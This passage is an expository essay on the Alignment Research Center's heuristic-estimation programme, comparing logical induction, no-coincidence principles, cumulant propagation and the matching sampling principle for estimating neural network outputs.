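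Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by brute-force search, and even to the nearest cent, 20 sentences have about 10^40 possible lists of prices. The theorems are about what happens eventually, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. The algorithm also can't direct its computation toward particular questions.

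### ARC's objection

ARC doesn't dispute these results, but Christiano and colleagues object that work on logical uncertainty has concentrated on coherence and on predicting the next case from earlier ones. If someone showed a system built along these lines the heuristic argument for the twin prime conjecture, it would not revise its probability for the conjecture. A logical inductor wouldn't because its only outside input is a list of theorems, and the argument isn't a theorem. A heuristic estimator would take the argument as input and respond immediately.

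They add that these systems would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing them predict well. The best defence of logical induction starts from this concession. The market already contains every efficient trader, including some that presume independence and correct for small primes. One of these could use Hardy and Littlewood's formula to bet on the number of twin primes below each power of ten. It would win as the deductive process reached the true counts, and its winnings would let it make larger bets and move prices further. Nobody would have to formalise the presumption of independence, because traders that used it well would come to dominate the others.

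The effect of this on the twin prime conjecture itself is less clear. Bets on counts are settled regularly, but a share in the conjecture pays out only if the axioms prove it. If they neither prove nor refute it, its price ends up strictly between $0 and $1, and none of the theorems above puts that price near $1. Checking cases doesn't guarantee a price near $1 either, even for simpler claims like Goldbach's conjecture. Logical inductors can't satisfy Gaifman's condition, so if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its price stays below $1.

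ARC's reply to the defence is in a footnote about neural networks. Christiano and colleagues grant that a network trained to predict mathematical truths may become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it has learned rather than how it learned it. The same reply works against the successful trader. It is somewhere in an infinite list of programs, and the theorems don't show which program it is or why its estimates are good.

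The reply fairly describes what ARC is after, but it doesn't count against logical induction, which was meant to solve a different problem and came with an algorithm and proofs.

### Samples and structure

The reply relies on a distinction between inductive estimates, which infer unseen cases from observed ones, and deductive estimates, which work forwards from the object's definition. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with a circuit C that outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs. If C output 1 on only 99% of inputs, this would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, so the true figure is very probably higher. They accept that this inductive evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument, because no overlooked consideration could undermine it.

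But the samples don't show why C outputs 1. They would be the same if someone scrambled the circuit beyond recognition without changing what it computes. A short proof that C always outputs 1 would have to identify the structure responsible, and would show which changes to the circuit preserve the result. ARC hopes that a heuristic argument can explain as much without giving certainty. An argument from structure can also sometimes quickly distinguish a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512), which would take about 2^256 samples.

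In ARC's treatment of sums, the same observations can support both kinds of estimate. Suppose C has ten input bits, giving 1,024 possible inputs, and the default guess for each output is 1/2. Someone tries 1,000 different inputs and always gets 1. A deductive estimator replaces those 1,000 guesses with the known values and keeps 1/2 for the other 24, which gives 1,012/1,024, or 98.8%. An inductive estimator also treats the 1,000 results as evidence about the other 24, so its estimate is nearly 100%. If C has 256 input bits, the same 1,000 results still give an inductive estimate of nearly 100%, but they barely move the deductive estimate from 50%.

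For Christiano and colleagues, the two differ in the direction of inference. Sampling reasons backwards from the circuit's outputs, which are consequences of its structure, to some unidentified cause. This difference doesn't depend on randomness. If a program chose the 1,000 inputs by a fixed, complicated formula, the procedure would be deterministic, but the estimate would be about as accurate and would explain no more.

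They admit that they can't define this distinction formally. Sampling even meets their bare definition of a heuristic estimator, so they exclude it by informal judgment. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs is a proof and therefore deductive. They accept that it explains the result but call it a bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ steps that each happen to work out. Real arguments also often mix the two kinds, as Pólya's did when he fitted his cut-off to the known density of the primes.

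### Unpredictable errors

ARC came closest to the older tradition in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The idea comes from Bayesian probability, where someone who expects to raise her estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so her best guess of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate. This is the martingale property. Logical inductors have a limiting version of it, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update".

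The 2024 paper's simplest version is iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of it, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

In words, when an estimator has seen only Π′, its estimate of the answer it will give after seeing all of Π should equal its current answer. The paper's example takes the sixth decimal digit of each of √101, √102, …, √120 and lets Y be the sum of these 20 digits, which is actually 78. With no further information, the estimator puts each digit at 4.5, so it estimates Y at 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Before seeing that proof, the estimator should still put its next estimate at 90, because the ten possible digits would lead to estimates between 85.5 and 94.5 that average 90.

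The approaches also differ in who should be unable to predict the errors. In logical induction, no efficient trader should be able to predict them in the long run. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in blog posts from 2015 and 2016, explored estimates that would look reasonable to a large, fixed class of formal "observers". ARC uses heuristic arguments in place of observers, and its estimator has to satisfy only the arguments it is given. Christiano and colleagues hope that this narrower goal will let an estimator handle a much broader range of possible observers.

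Iterated estimation has two weaknesses. A program could satisfy it by recognising questions about its own output and treating them as a special case. It also does little to constrain estimates for simple inputs, since every equation it yields includes the estimator's own code. ARC therefore tried a more objective requirement, called accuracy. Given a distribution of expressions Y and an easily computed predictor X, an estimate f is accurate with respect to X if (Y − f)X averages to zero. Adding a multiple of X to f would then not reduce its mean squared error.

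They first tested accuracy on the expected product of n random variables with a joint normal distribution and mean zero. That expected product is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables have three pairings, but 20 variables have 654,729,075. An argument might add up some of the terms efficiently, and the estimator must then combine two such partial sums. Suppose each covers 100 pairings. If they have no pairings in common, the best linear combination adds them. If they share 50, it multiplies each by 2/3 before adding them. So the estimator has to compute the overlap, and they proved that this is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They conjecture that non-linear combinations don't avoid the problem. Their sampling algorithm achieves approximate accuracy, but it can become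 very slow when the partial sums are nearly the same.

The second test was the permanent of a square matrix, which is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. It can be estimated simply from the row sums, the column sums or the sum of the whole matrix. Linear regression combines these three estimates into one that is accurate for matrices with random normal entries, but the combined estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries and so can't have a negative permanent. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with one entry equal to 10 and the rest zero has permanent 0, but the combined estimate is about −2.5. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the whole-matrix estimate gives the correct answer here and never gives a negative one for matrices without negative entries, but that formula isn't accurate in the required sense.

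Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation. They also disliked having to choose a distribution of expressions, which seems arbitrary when the question is about one particular quantity. They still believe that a good heuristic estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but in 2024 they had no version they were happy with.

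## Does every surprising mathematical fact have a reason?

A heuristic estimator can only use the arguments someone gives it. If some surprising facts hold for no reason, no argument will lead an estimator to predict them, however well ARC designs it. The programme therefore rests partly on the belief that surprising mathematical facts have reasons, even when they have no proofs.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a pattern Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and nothing obvious favours either remainder. Yet in a count of the primes up to a given number, those that leave 3 are almost always slightly ahead. They lead by 13 to 11 below 100, and by 4,808 to 4,783 below 100,000. The primes that leave 1 first take the lead at 26,861, and the others draw level at the next prime, 26,863.

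The explanation is that the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Number theorists have a heuristic reason to expect an even split between remainders 1 and 3 in a weighted count of prime powers, where a prime counts as 1 and the square of a prime as 1/2. The squares all add to the count for remainder 1, so an even split requires slightly fewer primes there. The squares of 64 odd primes are below 100,000, and each adds 1/2, so primes that leave remainder 3 should be ahead by about 32, give or take some fluctuation. The actual lead is 25.

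Christiano and colleagues think many decades passed before anyone recognised this argument. They state the bias the wrong way round in a footnote. A full proof is harder. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis isn't enough, because it is about the primes as a whole, not how they divide between remainders.

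### Soundness

The 2022 paper formalizes the belief as a property of estimators called soundness. A statement is heuristically implausible for an estimator if, for every threshold above zero, some set of arguments pushes the statement's estimated probability below the threshold and keeps it there whatever arguments are added later. An estimator is sound if no true statement is heuristically implausible for it.

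This requirement is strong, even though it only means that true statements must keep some chance of being true. Suppose a computer can check whether any given whole number has some property. If each number independently had a 99.9% chance of having it, the chance that the first 100,000 all have it would be about 4 × 10^(−44), and the chance that every whole number has it would be zero. So if every whole number does have the property and the estimator is sound, there must be an argument that exceptions are much rarer than that.

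Some estimators are trivially sound, such as one that never gives probability 0 without a disproof, or one that always follows the longest argument. Christiano and colleagues therefore care about soundness only in deductive estimators that also have the other properties they want. They doubt that anyone could prove an interesting estimator sound, since this would require proving that no grand coincidence ever happens.

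Soundness does not imply that every truth has a proof. John Conway argued in 2013 that quite simple truths of arithmetic may be unprovable, and Christiano and colleagues hold a similar view. One of Conway's examples repeats this rule: multiply an even number by 3/2, and replace an odd number by the whole number nearest to 3/4 of it. Starting from 8, this gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. If even and odd numbers turn up equally often, two steps multiply the number by 9/8 on average, so the sequence should grow without limit and never return to 8. This is a good reason to believe it never returns, but a proof would have to rule out every pattern of steps that could bring it back, and there may be no such proof.

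ARC's example is a function f with values 0 and 1 and no structure. The claim is that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin flips, the claim fails with probability about 4 × 10^(−29). But a proof would need to use some structure in f. Christiano and colleagues suspect that unprovability is normal, and that mathematicians rarely encounter it because they choose subjects where proofs are possible.

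They also predict that if someone thoroughly investigated an unexplained numerical regularity, an explanation would very probably turn up within months or years. Their evidence is an impression that most well-studied regularities already have explanations. They deny that this is a selection effect, arguing that an inexplicable regularity would be famous. That seems right for regularities that many people have tried to explain, but it gives little evidence about those that nobody has pursued. Chebyshev's bias fits the prediction only if for decades nobody tried very hard to explain it.

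### Gowers's principle and ARC's conjecture

Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. The reason is that it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are tiny.

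Gowers uses the principle to justify his belief that every digit appears equally often in π. If one digit were more common, there would have to be a reason, and almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. He also uses the principle to interpret the probability of an unproved statement, which he thinks is mainly about whether a reason for the statement is likely to exist. That can be uncertain even though the truth of the statement is fixed.

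Gowers restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements; otherwise it would be easy to refute. For example, someone could calculate the 1,001st to 1,020th digits of π and then state that π has those digits in those positions. The statement is true and had a prior chance of 10^(−20), but it has no explanation beyond the calculation. His criterion is roughly that a statement is less natural the more specific constants it needs, and this one needs twenty digits.

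In 2025, ARC published a computational version that replaces this judgment with a definition. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For a randomly chosen circuit, P would be an outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of the 3n-bit strings, each of these inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. The expected number of violations is then 2^n, and the chance of none is about exp(−2^n). With n = 10, there are 1,048,576 such inputs and 1,024 expected violations, so the chance of P is about 10^(−445).

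Some circuits do have P. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns final zeros into final ones. ARC conjectures that whenever a circuit has P, someone could point out the structure responsible. More precisely, it conjectures that there is an efficient program V, the verifier, that takes a circuit and a string of advice as input. For every circuit with P, some advice no longer than a fixed power of the circuit's size makes V accept, while for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

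There are too few circuits for P to arise by luck, so nobody has to judge whether a circuit is natural. ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n small gates. With n = 30, there are fewer than e^600,000 such circuits, while the chance of P is about e^(−1,000,000,000). Someone who searched all of them would not expect to find even one where P holds by luck. With the digits of π, by contrast, there are as many possible statements as strings of digits, so one of them has to be true.

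ARC took several attempts to word the conjecture. It first considered circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could test for this by trying a few random inputs, without advice. Ordinary deep random circuits also tend to give the same output for every input, so that property is unsurprising. Reversible circuits avoid both problems as far as ARC knows, though ARC would revise the conjecture if someone found another trivial verifier.

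The 99% matters because it lets V wrongly accept some circuits that lack P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. The expected number of violations is then only about one, so P holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this kind that have P, and the advice can't separate them from the rest by structure alone, so V will also accept some that lack P. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists have long expected to be false. NP = coNP means, roughly, that whenever "yes" answers to a kind of question have short proofs, "no" answers do too. Since NP = coNP would imply ARC's conjecture, refuting the conjecture would show that NP and coNP differ, which would also settle the P versus NP problem by showing that P ≠ NP. ARC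 thinks its conjecture is probably unprovable if true.

### Three doubts

Someone could accept every example so far and still doubt that one theory covers them all. Number theorists may combine logic with probability only because simple random models are often good approximations, in mathematics as elsewhere. If so, this practice doesn't call for a joint theory of proof and statistics, just as the usefulness of bell curves in biology doesn't call for a joint theory of statistics and biology. The twin prime argument doesn't answer this objection well, because its statistical step is separate from the hard theorems about prime gaps.

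Circuits give a better answer to the charge that ARC joined proofs and estimates by analogy alone. Suppose one part of a circuit searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and would make the circuit violate P if it found one, while another part scrambles bits and has only a small chance of causing a violation. A full explanation of why the circuit has P needs Wiles's theorem for the first part and a probability estimate for the second. So if surprising properties of circuits always have reasons (the no-coincidence principle), a language for stating those reasons must cover both proofs and estimates. This doesn't show that such a language would be simple or useful.

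Gödel's speed-up theorem raises a different difficulty. For any reasonable system of axioms, some statements have only enormously long proofs in that system but short proofs in a stronger one. If a reason had to be a proof in some fixed system, many reasons would be far too long for the advice string. ARC replies that a reason need not be a proof. V only has to accept the advice, and it can be wrong about some circuits.

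The reply removes the contradiction but leaves a hard case, which Christiano and colleagues call their best candidate counterexample. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. There are infinitely many proofs in ZFC, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one almost certainly would. So a sound estimator needs an argument against that conclusion. One candidate is that the axioms describe a universe of sets built up in stages, which makes it plausible that something satisfies them all. Christiano and colleagues can't say whether a good estimator would accept this argument, and they exclude such cases from their prediction about practice.

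Cryptography shows that a reason can exist and still be impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from its code beyond what it computes. If someone scrambled a circuit with P in this way, its structure would be hidden from any efficient observer. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because the advice only has to exist, and it could include the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. But ARC wants to explain actual neural networks, so it needs advice that it can find. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) describes ARC's plan to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This would help only if training reveals structure that can't be found in the finished weights.

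### Tracking correlations

An estimator given the right advice still has to combine it into a number. For the small circuit described earlier, treating every gate as independent gave 30/64 instead of the true value, 2/8, because two gates shared an input. The obvious fix is to track some of the correlations.

The 2022 paper applies this to circuits that add and multiply numbers, with independent inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. If the estimator tracks only averages, it estimates the average of z² for an input z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true value is 1. Tracking covariances, which measure how pairs of quantities vary together, fixes this. Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, that of two is their covariance, and that of three is the part of their joint behaviour that the means and covariances don't account for. Cumulant propagation works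 through the circuit gate by gate, computing the cumulants of each new value from earlier ones. An argument is a list of the groups worth tracking, and the estimator generalizes the presumption of independence by setting every other cumulant to zero.

The method has all the properties ARC asked for except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. Nobody has listed the pair X and Z, so the estimator sets their covariance to 0. It then calculates

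E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square can't be negative. If X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, they must be correlated with each other, and a natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This raises the estimate to 0.42. For covariances, an estimator can avoid the problem by tracking every pair, which takes more time but is feasible. For larger groups, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would break linearity and discard information the estimator had already gathered. This problem was ARC's main obstacle to formalising the presumption of independence in 2022, and ARC met similar difficulties with the permanent in 2024.

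### Matching sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed the goal for its estimation methods. It had wanted estimates that satisfy a list of abstract properties, but had no measure of when a method was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes such a measure, called the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, for any kind of neural network, there should be an estimator that analyses the network's structure and predicts its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time.

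ARC compares the estimator with random sampling. Averaging the outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator's squared error must be no larger, and it may take about as long as those 1/ε² runs. It also receives advice about the network's structure, which can be no longer than a constant multiple of the length of the network's description. Because the advice could otherwise just state the answer, ARC adds a second, randomly chosen input and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over that input's values. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", ARC's newer word for deductive, which still has no formal definition.

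ARC's case for the principle rests on the no-coincidence principle. Suppose a naive calculation predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on half its inputs, but it actually does so on 49% of them. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. A gap that size can't be chance over 2^100 inputs, so there must be structure behind it. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, and the advice can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations by coincidence. Then the advice can list the ten bits, and the estimator has time to find the count by checking every combination.

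The hope is that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling in every case will do far better in cases with a lot of structure. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10^(−18). Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see it once, while estimating the three chances separately takes about three million runs.

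*Competing with sampling* reports that cumulant propagation competes with sampling on random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks with randomly chosen weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the method is substantially more efficient than sampling when the layers are wide. This is the best evidence so far that ARC's approach can produce working algorithms. But the method doesn't solve the problem of negative squares in general. These networks are also untrained, and in a trained network the cumulants the method drops may be the largest. In 2025, ARC had made only partial progress on networks with one trained layer.

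The 2026 post still explains mechanistic estimation with an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 is given the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average value. Like the deductive estimate for a circuit described earlier, a mechanistic estimate uses the values already computed and a default guess for the rest. The default here is 0, because neither +1 nor −1 seems favoured, and the estimator treats the values of different numbers as uncorrelated. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the full sum grows little faster than it would if the values were coin flips, which supports this assumption, at least for the total.

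ARC has made much less progress on finding the structure that the no-coincidence principle predicts. The post proposes that advice might take the form of short programs that could have generated a network's weights, but describes these ideas as half-baked. ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial example, and the post calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". ARC has continued to work on random networks and has started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimation algorithms for them. Christiano had left to work on AI safety for the US government, but was head of ARC again by November 2026, when Patel interviewed him (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).
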